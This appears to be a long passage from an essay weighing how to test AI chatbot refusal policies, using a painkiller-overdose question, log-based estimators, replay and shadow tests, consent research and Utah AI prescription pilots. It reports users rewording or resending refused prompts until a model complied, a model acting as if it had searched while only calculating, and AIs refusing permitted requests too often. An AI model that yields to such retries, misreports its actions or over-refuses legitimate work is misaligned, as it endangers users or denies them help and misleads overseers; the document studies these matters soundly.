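A study with volunteers could supply some of the missing data on what users do after a chatbot replies. If 10,000 parents of toddlers signed up for a year and 1 in 50 asked the chatbot about a suspected poisoning, the study would include 200 cases. The company could compare two replies that experts consider acceptable by measuring how quickly parents phoned a poison line after each. A study of this size wouldn't detect a small difference in deaths, but it could show that one reply gets parents to call ten minutes sooner.

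A volunteer study would tell the company much less about people in crisis. Few of them would volunteer, and a responsible study would try to screen them out. At the 0.07% rate of possible psychosis or mania that OpenAI found, a typical group of 981 users would include, on average, fewer than one such person. Even if all 981 volunteers finished a study unharmed, by the rule of three the result would exclude only rates of serious harm above about 1 in 330. People who plan to harm someone else are also unlikely to sign up for a study that records their conversations.

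Studies that last an hour also measure only what people like at the time. A parent may resent a chatbot that insists on a phone call but be grateful the next day. Users' behavior after real refusals is better evidence than ratings, but it may not show whether anyone was hurt.

Volunteers are most useful for choosing between replies that are all reasonably safe. They can show whether people understand a refusal, notice that a reply is incomplete and know whom to call. Their ratings can't establish that giving out the figure is safe, and a company that cited the ratings for that purpose would be misusing them.

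### Whether people object to experiments or to what is in them

Meyer's defence of corporate experiments relies partly on 16 survey studies that Meyer and colleagues published in 2019. The studies had 5,873 participants and covered nine subjects, from health care to self-driving cars.

In one scenario, a hospital director wants staff to remember a list of safety steps. The director could print the steps on staff badges, put them on a poster, or test each method on randomly chosen patients and keep whichever works better. Participants rated the experiment as less appropriate than either the badge or the poster alone. People with more education and professionals in the relevant field objected about as much as others did.

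In a scenario discussed in the economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Why Do Experiments Make People Uneasy?* (2019), a doctor can prescribe drug A to everyone, prescribe drug B to everyone, or assign the two at random for a year and then choose. Participants knew nothing that favoured either drug, but they still thought the experiment was worse. This makes it less likely that people disliked the experiment with badges and posters because it included the option they liked less. Meyer and colleagues found the same objection when chance determined people's treatment under every option, so randomness alone can't explain it. Some participants seemed to think that experts should already know what works, or that an organization needs consent to impose a policy on half of a group but not on all of it.

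Rob Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn concluded the opposite in *Critical Condition*, that people judge an experiment by the worst policy it tests. In six studies, participants judged either a company's change of policy or an experiment to test it. When they accepted every policy in an experiment, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal results and no consent. They objected to an experiment if they found one of its policies unacceptable, but less than they objected to the policy itself.

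The same three researchers then criticized the statistics behind the 2019 result. Suppose 20 of 100 people object to the badge and a different 20 object to the poster. All 40 have a reason to object to an experiment that includes both. Comparing only the totals makes the experiment look twice as unpopular as either policy, even though nobody minds experiments as such. A fairer test compares each person's rating of the experiment with the same person's rating of whichever policy they like less. In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) report that they tested seven of the nine scenarios with the corrected analysis, and the effect disappeared in all seven.

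Meyer's group replied with new data in Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*. This time, each of the 1,955 participants across five studies rated both policies and the experiment. Many still disapproved of an experiment while approving of both policies in it, so the 2019 result wasn't purely a statistical mistake.

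Later studies have not settled how common this aversion is. Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed American clinicians and members of the public during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that many people in both groups still preferred giving everyone an untested treatment to running a trial (*Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, 2024). But Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis titled their 2023 paper *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*. Most likely, some people dislike some experiments as such, and the details of the scenario matter a great deal.

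None of these studies asked about refusals, but the two sides make different predictions about them. Suppose a company wants to compare two replies that both refer the user to a poison line. If *Critical Condition* is right, people who would accept either reply should accept the test. If Heck and colleagues are right, a fair number will object to the test anyway, and the company would get less criticism for switching everyone to the new reply without testing it.

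The disagreement matters much less for a looser arm that gives out the painkiller figure, because anyone who thinks a chatbot should never give the figure will object to the test on either account. Some may object less to the test than to giving everyone the figure, as participants did in *Critical Condition*. That makes sense because a test exposes fewer people, but these objectors would still reject both options.

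A company could run its own survey to learn whether people object to a test itself or to one of the replies it compares. Respondents would rate each of the two replies as a policy for everyone, then rate a test that compares them. If a person's rating of the test isn't lower than both of their other ratings, the objection is probably to one of the replies. The survey should mention both the parent and the person in crisis, because respondents who read only about a worried parent will naturally want the chatbot to answer.

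### How much it matters to be told

*Critical Condition* might suggest that companies needn't bother with consent as long as every arm is acceptable. Patients who think about their own care see it somewhat differently. *Willingness to participate in pragmatic dialysis trials* reports a survey of 200 people on dialysis, a treatment that does the work of failed kidneys. The researchers described trials of blood pressure treatment and asked whether the patients would want their clinic to join. The share who said yes depended on how the trial handled consent:

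| Approach | Patients willing |
| --- | --- |
| Patients have to agree first | 84% |
| Patients can opt out | 82% |
| The clinic only notifies patients | 81% |
| The clinic tells patients nothing | 66% |

Patients' support was about the same whether the clinic asked their permission or only informed them, but it was at least 15 percentage points lower if the clinic told them nothing. Support did not clearly depend on how much freedom the trial left doctors or how much of the patients' time it took. These results don't really contradict *Critical Condition*, since two-thirds of patients would have accepted even a trial that nobody told them about. But the other third is a large group to overrule when a short notice would win over about half of them.

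Notifying users is easy when both arms of an experiment are safe, so a company that compares two poison line messages has little excuse for not doing so. However, the dialysis figures do not support testing an arm in which the AI refuses less. The patients were considering treatment from a clinic that knew them, and nobody asked whether they would accept an arm that could help someone take an overdose.

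Miller, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials*, asked 2,004 Americans about a design in which researchers first assign people at random and then ask for specific consent only from those who would get the new treatment. The rest continue with their usual care. About 75% would recommend that an ethics board approve this design, and people who understood it better were more likely to approve. Fewer were comfortable being in such a trial themselves.

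A chatbot company could copy the design by choosing some users at random and offering them fuller answers about medicines, with a warning about the risks. Everyone else would stay under the present policy and lose nothing. The results would be harder to interpret because users who accept the offer may differ from those who decline, so a fair comparison has to include everyone who received the offer.

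This makes a test larger and more harmful. Suppose that fuller answers double the risk of serious harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000, but only half the users accept them. If those who accept and those who decline start with the same risk, the average risk among everyone who got the offer rises only to 1.5 in 10,000. By the earlier calculation, the company would then need about 785,000 users in each arm instead of 235,000, and could expect about 39 extra people to be harmed instead of 24. Respecting people's choices still matters, but here it would mean that more people get hurt before the company has an answer. The offer would also not protect third parties, such as a partner whom a user wanted to poison.

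### Whether dislike is a moral reason

A company has a practical reason to care if people dislike its experiments, since users who feel tricked may leave or stop asking its AI about medicines. Whether it also has a moral reason depends on what they dislike about the experiments.

If people oppose a test because they wrongly assume that the company already knows which reply is safer, their objection is unfounded. The company should explain the uncertainty to them, but it needn't give up a useful test because of their mistake.

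Other objections are about how the company treats people. The dialysis patients who would accept a trial only with a notice want to know what is happening to them. They haven't misunderstood anything, and they would have a legitimate complaint if the clinic kept it from them. This kind of objection gives a company a moral reason to tell people about a test and let them leave, but not necessarily to cancel it.

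Many people might object to one of the arms because they think a chatbot should never tell an anonymous stranger how much of a drug is dangerous. They could be wrong about the facts, but they may also be expressing a view about how many parents would have to be helped to make up for one death. No trial can settle that question, so a company should take the public's view seriously and not just substitute its own.

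Meyer argues that avoiding experiments has a moral downside too. In Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, she says that it leaves decisions to the intuitions of whoever runs a company or a hospital. In her presentation of the 2019 results, she adds that organizations that can randomize often have an ethical obligation to do so, to learn what their policies do. This is a good argument against complacency about refusals, since AI companies already apply untested refusal policies to millions of people. But an obligation to find out doesn't entitle a company to use any method it likes, and volunteers can answer some of its questions at much lower risk.

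If 75% of people in a survey approve of a test, they haven't consented to it for the other 25%, or even for themselves. Some of Miller and colleagues' respondents, for example, were reluctant to take part. The people at greatest risk may also be too few to affect the result. A survey of 2,000 adults could find overwhelming support for answering the painkiller question while including hardly anyone who has recently thought about taking an overdose. People who have survived a suicide attempt could tell the company much more about that risk than another 2,000 members of the general public.

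Rethinking Clinical Trials, a site about research in ordinary medical care, suggests that doctors could reduce people's aversion by telling patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better, and then asking, "Would you be willing to help us find out?" A company could honestly say this to parents about two versions of a poison line message, but not to someone planning an overdose about whether to give them the figure, because nearly every expert is sure which would be better for that person.

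## Learning from conversation logs without running an experiment

An experiment on users is harder to justify if the company could have learned the same thing from conversations it already has. The Nuremberg Code allows experiments on people only when researchers can't get the knowledge any other way, and the Belmont commission wanted them to ask whether they needed human subjects at all. A company that wants to know whether it refuses too much should therefore start with its logs, since studying them puts nobody at new physical risk.

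Conversation logs are hard to learn from because the log of a refusal doesn't show what would have happened if the AI had answered. Several methods get around part of this missing-outcome problem.

### Refusals that happen by chance

A language model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same model may refuse a question one time and answer it the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small open models 876 harmful prompts, 20 times each, varying the random seed and settings. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got more than one kind of response, such as a refusal in one run and a partial answer in another.

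Kireyev uses this variation as a *natural experiment*, a comparison based on differences that nobody set up for research. If two people type the same prompt and the model refuses only one of them, the refusal is a likely explanation for any difference in what they do next. In one log, ten conversations opened with the same request for a story in which a character from the film *Encanto* hypnotizes her cousin. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and wrote the story once.

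The method is called RAW, for "Refusal Aversion in the Wild", and works as follows:

1. An AI judge labels the model's first reply in each conversation as a refusal (T = 1) or not (T = 0).
2. Software turns the user's first message into 1,024 numbers that represent its content, and adds a score for how risky it looks. Together these are X. Kireyev drops messages that score close to zero for risk.
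3. The outcome Y is 1 if the user sends another message after the model's first reply, and 0 if not.
4. A statistical model compares the refused conversations with answered ones that began in much the same way.

The quantity to be estimated, or *estimand*, is

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1],

where Y(1) is what the user would do after a refusal and Y(0) is what the same user would do after an answer. In words, τ is the change that refusing made to the share of users who carried on, counting only the conversations that the model did refuse.

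Nobody can observe Y(0) in those conversations, so Kireyev trains one program to predict m(X), the chance that a user who sent X would continue after an answer, and another to predict e(X), the chance that the model refuses X. With N refused conversations, the estimate is

τ ≈ (1/N) × [sum over refused conversations of (Y − m(X)) − sum over answered conversations of e(X)/(1 − e(X)) × (Y − m(X))].

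The first sum compares what refused users did with what the program predicted they would have done after an answer. The second corrects the program's errors by comparing its predictions with what users did when they got an answer, giving the most weight to prompts that the model usually refuses. Statisticians call this estimator *doubly robust* because, with enough data, it gives the correct result if either m or e is accurate.

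One of the nine refused *Encanto* users left. The program had given that user a 29% chance of continuing after an answer, so the conversation contributes −0.29 to the total. But the user who got the story also left, despite a predicted chance of 37%, and that adds back about 0.37. This pair gives no sign that the refusal put anyone off. (The two predictions differ because each comes from a program trained without that conversation.)

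Kireyev applied RAW to 15 models in two public collections of chats, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Some models appear in more than one set of conversations, which makes 19 combinations of model and dataset. Thirteen had enough data for a precise estimate, and seven of those showed a significant drop in the share of users who continued:

| Model and conversations | Drop (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
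| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, March 2023 (risky prompts) | 17.4 | 6.5–28.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 (risky prompts) | 13.4 | 7.1–19.7 |
| Vicuna-33b | 11.9 | 7.7–16.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 (risky prompts) | 9.8 | 4.9–14.8 |
| GPT-4o (general traffic) | 7.6 | 2.7–12.6 |
| Vicuna-13b | 7.1 | 1.4–12.7 |
| GPT-4o (risky prompts) | 2.9 | 1.5–4.4 |

The other six showed no effect that Kireyev could distinguish from zero. The newest conversations date from July 2025, so the figures describe old models. The figures also depend on who is asking, as the two rows for GPT-4o show, so a company can't assume another company's figure applies to its own users.

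Users of the model Koala-13b were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the gap shrank to about 3 points when Kireyev compared similar prompts. People who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever reply they get.

### How far to trust the estimates

RAW assumes that X captures everything that affects both the refusal and the user's next step. This may be false, because some users add wording meant to trick the model, and the 1,024 numbers may not capture it. If the model refuses those users more often and they would have left sooner anyway, RAW will wrongly count their early departure as an effect of the refusal.

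Kireyev calculates that, for six of the 13 combinations, such a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal between matched conversations to overturn the result. Only four of those six are among the seven combinations with a significant drop. The result for Vicuna-13b was no longer significant when a second AI judge did the labelling.

Researchers in other fields have compared this kind of adjustment with real experiments, with mixed results. *Close Enough?* (2022) examined 663 advertising experiments at Facebook and found that two standard methods couldn't reliably recover the true effects, even with detailed data on users. Adjustment has done better in medicine, where *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* reports that studies built from patient records agreed with randomized trials 79% of the time on one measure and 69% on another.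 RAW has an advantage over the Facebook methods because some of the variation it uses is random, whereas Facebook chose its ads to suit each user. The best check would be a randomized test of refusals, but RAW is supposed to replace that experiment.

It is also unclear what counts as leaving. Someone who abandons a refused chat and pastes the same prompt into a new one is counted as having left the first. This may be common, since in the three largest WildChat sets, both chats in at least 77% of the closely matched pairs came from the same internet address. The negative results held when Kireyev compared only chats from different users.

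RAW is also least informative about the models and topics with the most consistent refusals. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, often so predictably that Kireyev couldn't get a precise estimate. Larsen found that, on average, 99% of the replies to each self-harm prompt fell into the same category, compared with 57% for prompts about copyrighted text. Larsen had only 15 self-harm prompts, but if the pattern holds, a company will learn more about copyright prompts than about self-harm prompts from chance refusals.

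### What users vote for

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare replies from two models and vote for the better one. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each based on a single prompt. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand, then trained a classifier to label the rest.

Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons. Ethical refusals won 8%, and only 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer. Technical refusals, such as saying that the model can't look up today's gold price, did better, winning 16%. Replies that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task did about as well as ordinary answers overall, although they won only 27% when compared directly with them.

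Seventy percent of the prompts that drew ethical refusals had passed an automatic filter. Many of these were jokes or questions about cheating in video games, and Pasch suggests that models were refusing too much. That is probably true of the jokes. But a prompt with no threatening words, such as a bare question about a painkiller dose, can pass a filter and still be dangerous to answer. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when the filter had flagged the prompt and 7% when it hadn't, so users seldom preferred a refusal even when it had an obvious reason.

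Chatbot Arena votes exaggerate how much users dislike refusals in one way, because voters see the other model's answer beside the refusal, while an ordinary user sees only the refusal. Pasch also notes that people choose to take part in Chatbot Arena and may not resemble other users.

### Reweighting old conversations

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would have performed by reweighting records made under an old one. Suppose a chatbot answers a certain question 20% of the time, and the company wonders what would happen if it answered 60% of the time. Each answered conversation in the log then counts 0.6/0.2 = 3 times, and each refused one counts 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 times. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the general formula:

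estimated score = (1/n) × sum over n conversations of [new policy's chance of giving the reply / old policy's chance of giving it] × score.

If answers score 0.5 on average and refusals 0.1, the old policy averaged 0.18 per question and the new one would average 0.34. The company learns this without changing what anyone sees. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applies this approach to an AI health coach. It evaluates one message at a time and makes no claim about long-term results.

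If the old policy answered only 1% of the time, each answer would count 60 times, and a few odd conversations could swing the result. If it never answered, there would be no answers to reweight. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that this leaves an error that more data can't remove. The old policy must have given every reply that the new one might give, a condition called full support. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) points out that an old policy with no randomness never satisfies this condition. A rule to refuse every painkiller question is such a policy.

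The error can also make a dangerous policy look safe, because the formula in effect gives a score of 0 to any reply that nobody has received. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example in which scores run from −1 to 0, where 0 is the best. A bad policy averages −0.7, a good one −0.1, and the bad one takes untried actions 60% of the time. Suppose those untried actions all score −1 and the bad policy's other actions average −0.25. The formula counts only the other actions, so it gives the bad policy 0.4 × (−0.25) = −0.1, the same as the good one. If a company scored each overdose as −1 and everything else as 0, this method could lead it to conclude that answering a question it had always refused would hurt nobody, even if the answers would cause overdoses.

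Sachdeva and colleagues consider three ways to handle replies the company has never tried. The company could forbid them, which in this case means never loosening the rule. It could guess their scores from similar cases, but it doesn't know whether the painkiller question resembles the questions it does answer. Or it could consider only policies that seldom use untried replies, an approach that worked particularly well in the researchers' tests. That limits how far an estimate can be wrong, but the company still wouldn't know whether the newly answered requests had gone well.

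*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) describes a way to learn even from a rigid rule, by using cases near the cutoff. If a filter blocks everything with a risk score above 0.8, requests at 0.79 and 0.81 are probably similar, so the company can compare what happened after each. The company would learn little about requests far above the cutoff.

Another difficulty is that users may choose their own model. Someone who is tired of refusals may switch to a model that refuses less, and may also rate its replies differently from other users. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, prove that a log alone can't correct for this difference, even if it is large. Under certain assumptions, a small randomized experiment can, if the company also reruns each model on stored prompts to see what it would have written. The log then only makes the estimate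 more precise. But the experiment has to include the kinds of reply the company wants to judge. For example, it can't show the effect of giving the painkiller figure if nobody in it received that figure.

### Replays and shadow tests

Rerunning a model on old prompts is useful even without an experiment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes real conversations, cuts each one off after a message from the user, and has an unreleased model write the next reply, which no user sees. AI graders then count how often the model misbehaves.

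Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations and checked predictions from replayed conversations against what happened after release. For types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half, the replays correctly predicted a rise or fall 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time. The worst error involved a model that used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the replay software and the live product.

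With replays, a company could find out how often a looser model would give the painkiller figure, and poison specialists could read the answers before any parent or person in crisis did. They might notice that the model gives the dose without warning that an overdose can be serious before symptoms appear. However, OpenAI's sample excluded temporary chats and users who don't let it use their data to improve its models, and people who ask about overdoses may be especially likely to want that privacy. Williams and colleagues also warn that a million replays will probably miss a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations.

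Companies mostly use AI judges to grade all these replies because experts are expensive. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) warns that a judge that overrates flattering replies can rank a worse model above a better one. OpenAI's test of the flattering GPT-4o went wrong in much the same way, except that the judges were users.

Companies can also run a shadow test, in which a new safeguard checks live conversations but doesn't change the replies. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a test Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The safeguard screens for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A low-compute check of the model's internal activity covered every exchange and passed about 5.5% of them to a classifier that uses more compute. The system would have refused 0.05% of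 queries.

The size of the improvement depends on the comparison. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes it as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, a figure from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which used a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues list a rate of 0.073% for the previous generation on live traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Anthropic's summary also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, whereas the paper gives it as the share of all queries that the system flagged. A shadow test counts flags without showing which were mistakes, so someone has to read the flagged conversations to find out.

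A company could shadow-test a looser safeguard too, by recording which current refusals it would lift. Shadow tests raise a moral problem if the new safeguard flags a dangerous answer that the old one lets through, because the company then has a record of the danger and has decided not to act on it. Keeping the test short and having someone check the most alarming cases would reduce this problem.

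### Harm that never reaches the log

All these methods rely on what happens inside the chat. A company can count further messages, votes and flags, but it seldom learns whether anyone was hurt. In RAW, Y is 0 for a user who gets bored, a parent who runs to the phone and a person who takes an overdose. Some users do report back, for instance that the child is now vomiting, and a company could search for such messages, but they would seldom include the worst cases.

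The company could learn more by matching users to hospital records. But it would first have to identify those users, and many people ask a chatbot about overdoses because they can do so anonymously.

The duty to use the least risky source still allows some experiments, since some knowledge isn't in the logs, but it limits what they may be for. A company shouldn't put users in an arm with looser refusals to learn how often a new model would give the figure, because replaying logged conversations can show that. It also can't claim to have no alternative if it hasn't asked poison specialists to read the replies. The main question left after that work is what people do with the model's answer.

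### Whether chance refusals are already an experiment

A chatbot that answers the painkiller question 40% of the time already assigns people to an answer or a refusal by chance. None of them agreed to this, and no ethics board approved it. It still isn't research by the Belmont commission's definition, because nobody designed it to test anything. Studying the results afterwards adds almost no risk, and declining to study them would not protect anyone. But users have some claim to a say in how researchers use their conversations, and Kireyev acknowledges that people who agreed to the release of their chats didn't specifically expect this kind of study.

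The company's ethical position changes once it knows about the 40% rate. If it leaves the rate alone because the variation produces useful data, it is running a looser and a stricter arm without the safeguards of a proper trial. RAW gives the company a reason to leave the rate alone, because a model whose refusals are consistent produces little usable data.

Random refusals also protect people poorly. If the model refuses 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, a parent who asks once will probably get nothing, but someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting the figure. Kireyev found users doing something like this with GPT-3.5. After a refusal, 41% of those who continued sent an empty message, which made the model try again. It often produced what it had just refused.

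A company can't remove all of this variation. Even at the setting meant to eliminate randomness, Larsen found that 5% to 12% of prompts got different kinds of reply, though some of those differences were mistakes by the AI judge. But when the company finds large variation on a dangerous question, it should decide which reply is better and give that one consistently. If it can't decide, it has a reason to propose a trial openly.

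### When lost users become a reason to refuse less

Kireyev warns that a company could use RAW to make its chatbot more engaging by having it refuse fewer harmful requests. Labelling 1,000 conversations costs about 30 cents and gives the company a precise figure for the users it loses by refusing, but not for the overdoses that refusals prevent. When the company sets its policy, it is likely to give a measured loss of 13 points more weight than those overdoses.

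The figure is also a poor guide to whether users are better off. Across the 13 combinations, 58% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or reworded the request, and another 20% tried to trick or pressure the model into complying. A company that counted these messages as engagement would be treating attempts to get around its safeguards as a good sign. And if a refusal tells a parent to stop typing and phone a poison line, and the parent does, RAW counts the parent as a lost user.

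A safer use of these results is to improve the wording of refusals. With the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals lost 16.6 points and long ones lost 9.6. Pasch likewise found that longer ethical refusals won more votes, as did those that engaged with what the user had asked. Neither result comes from a randomized comparison of wordings, but a company could act on both without answering any request it now refuses.

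Kireyev asks companies that use RAW to report the harms and benefits of refusing as well as its effect on engagement. For the painkiller question, they would have to admit that they measured only its effect on engagement.

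## Supervised trials, ethics review and law

Even after reading its logs and replaying old conversations, a company may not know what people do with the painkiller figure. If it runs an experiment to find out, it can adopt the safeguards of a medical trial. A supervised trial assigns people to arms at random, as an A/B test does, but outsiders approve a written plan before anyone joins, and people who don't work on the product can stop the trial.

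### What supervision adds to an A/B test

The written plan, or *protocol*, sets out who may join, what each arm gets, which results count and how the researchers will analyse them. Without one, a company can switch its main measure from safety to user satisfaction after seeing poor safety results in the arm where the AI refuses less.

Suppose the company recruits adults and tells them it is comparing replies about medicines. In both arms the chatbot asks whether anyone has swallowed the pills and gives the number of a poison line. In the looser arm it also gives the painkiller figure. The protocol excludes anyone who shows signs of crisis. Its two outcomes are how soon people phone the poison line and how many go to hospital with poisoning.

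An independent board then reviews the protocol. For this trial, it should include a toxicologist, someone who answers calls to a poison line, a suicide researcher and a person who has survived a suicide attempt. The board might well reject the looser arm, because the figure may add nothing useful to a reply that already sends people to a poison line.

A *data and safety monitoring board* checks a trial's results as they come in. Its members are usually doctors and statisticians from outside the research team. They can see which group is doing worse, and they advise whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

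Somebody also has to read the conversations. A poison specialist on duty could see them as they happen, with names removed, and join the chat if someone seems to be in danger. The monitoring board would see the number of people harmed in each arm, plus transcripts of the serious cases. The company's product staff would see nothing until the trial ended. Volunteers would have to agree to all this beforehand, and some people would decline for that reason.

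A specialist could easily read 200 such conversations a year. But detecting a doubling of a 1 in 10,000 risk would require a trial of 470,000 people, and spending five minutes on each person's conversation would take about 20 years of full-time work.

### When the trial must stop

Staff who check a test repeatedly and stop as soon as a difference looks significant may be reacting to chance. If two arms of the test are equally safe, one check at the usual 5% standard gives a false alarm 5% of the time, but five evenly spaced checks raise that to about 14%. Statisticians therefore set a *stopping rule* in advance for how strong the evidence must be at each check to end the test.

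The statistician Abraham Wald devised a rule during the Second World War that researchers can apply after every new case. Suppose the arms are the same size. If they are equally safe, each new case of serious harm has a 1/2 chance of coming from the looser arm. If the looser arm doubles the risk, the chance is 2/3. After L cases in the looser arm and S in the stricter arm, the evidence for a doubling is

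(4/3)ᴸ × (2/3)ˢ,

since (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3 and (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. To keep false alarms to about 5% and catch a real doubling about 80% of the time, the trial stops for harm when this reaches 0.8/0.05 = 16. It also ends if the number falls to 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, because a doubling then looks unlikely.

| Serious cases in the stricter arm | Serious cases in the looser arm that stop the trial |
| --- | --- |
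| 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 13 |
| 5 | 17 |
| 10 | 24 |

If the risk really doubles, the trial ends on average after about 35 cases, with roughly 12 more people harmed in the looser arm than in the stricter one. The earlier test with a fixed size harmed about 24 extra people. (Part of the saving comes from looking only for an increase in harm, while the earlier test looked for a difference in either direction.)

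Ten poisonings are far too many to allow while waiting for statistical proof. The protocol should also require a pause after any death or serious poisoning that an answer may have contributed to, and the monitoring board should read the transcript before anyone else joins the trial.

Neither rule works if the company doesn't hear about the harm. Volunteers would have to give contact details, and the researchers would have to follow up with anyone who stopped replying. If the researchers assumed those people were unharmed, the trial might never stop.

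The protocol also needs a plan for anyone who gets hurt. For research with more than minimal risk, the Common Rule requires researchers to say whether treatment or compensation will be available, but it doesn't require them to provide either. In the painkiller trial, the specialist should be able to send an ambulance, and the company should pay for treatment. The plan should cover both the volunteer and any partner the volunteer poisons.

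### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah supervises some AI products in a similar way, but without a comparison group. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a licensing regulator to relax a state rule for one product. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, such a pilot lasts at most 12 months, with up to two one-year extensions, and the office can end it at any time for any reason.

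In October 2026, the company Nolla Health announced a pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. The AI examines a questionnaire and a face scan, then chooses from a list of approved creams and other topical treatments. Physicians check less as the pilot goes on, according to the company's account in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026):

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' part |
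| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | The rest | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot with one physician in stage 1, daily reviews in stage 2 and weekly reviews of a sample in stage 3. To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

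The requirement of no serious adverse events is a weak test of safety. By the rule of three, if none occur among 100 patients, the risk could still be as high as 3%, and if none occur among 500, it could still be as high as 0.6%. That uncertainty is tolerable for mild acne, where few treatments of this kind could do lasting damage. But if an answer about painkillers caused one death in 10,000 people, there would be a 94% chance of no such deaths in a pilot with 600 people.

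Patients have more protection than users in an ordinary A/B test. They are adults who give informed consent, and they can message a physician at any time. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical or medical harm. The company must also carry insurance or be able to cover claims itself. But patients pay for the service, from $4.99 a month, while trial volunteers usually take part for free.

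### What doctors learned from an AI's refusals

An earlier Utah pilot is more relevant to over-refusal. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. It declines uncertain cases and refers those patients to a physician. During the first phase, physicians reviewed its refusals as well as its approvals.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review these agreed 91% of the time. Physicians thought the AI was overly cautious in 31% of the clinical cases it declined. If that rate held for everything it declined, about 9 of every 100 patients who asked for a refill were wrongly delayed.

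Having a physician review the refills an AI declined is a practical way to find over-refusals, because the physician can approve a refill without the AI having to take a risk. A chatbot company could similarly have poison specialists review refused questions and reply where they thought an answer would help. But a physician's agreement with the AI doesn't prove that the patient did well. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

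Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications. The state's FAQ says its agreements ensure a company "gains nothing by escalating less." These aims can conflict, since a company that sells refills presumably wants its AI to approve more of them.

Utah also changed the rule for leaving the first phase. Doctronic originally had to fill 250 prescriptions in total, but now it must fill 250 in each group of medications. Under the old rule, a good record with common drugs could have let the AI prescribe drugs from a riskier group that physicians had hardly checked.

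A third pilot, run by Legion Health, renews psychiatric medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* sets higher targets of more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. The AI must hand the patient to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidality.

About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible vulnerabilities, which the office thought were unlikely to harm typical users.

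Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had begun. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend it, but the board could only advise. The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was still reviewing every refill (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The board has since set up a working group that discusses new proposals with the office.

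The state's reply is reasonable for the first phase but doesn't settle whether later phases are safe. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that in such pilots human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". If physicians check a random 10% of cases, they have a 90% chance of missing any one dangerous prescription, unless someone reports a problem.

Utah would probably not approve a pilot that answered the painkiller question. Its pilots have so far excluded emergencies and unstable patients, and the office says it is less willing to test a use when mistakes would be serious and hard to undo.

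### An AI aid in Kenyan clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) describes a larger study, with a comparison group, by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. An aid based on GPT-4o checked clinicians' notes during each visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, where red meant a likely serious mistake. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians got the aid and compared visits with and without it, covering 39,849 visits across 15 clinics.

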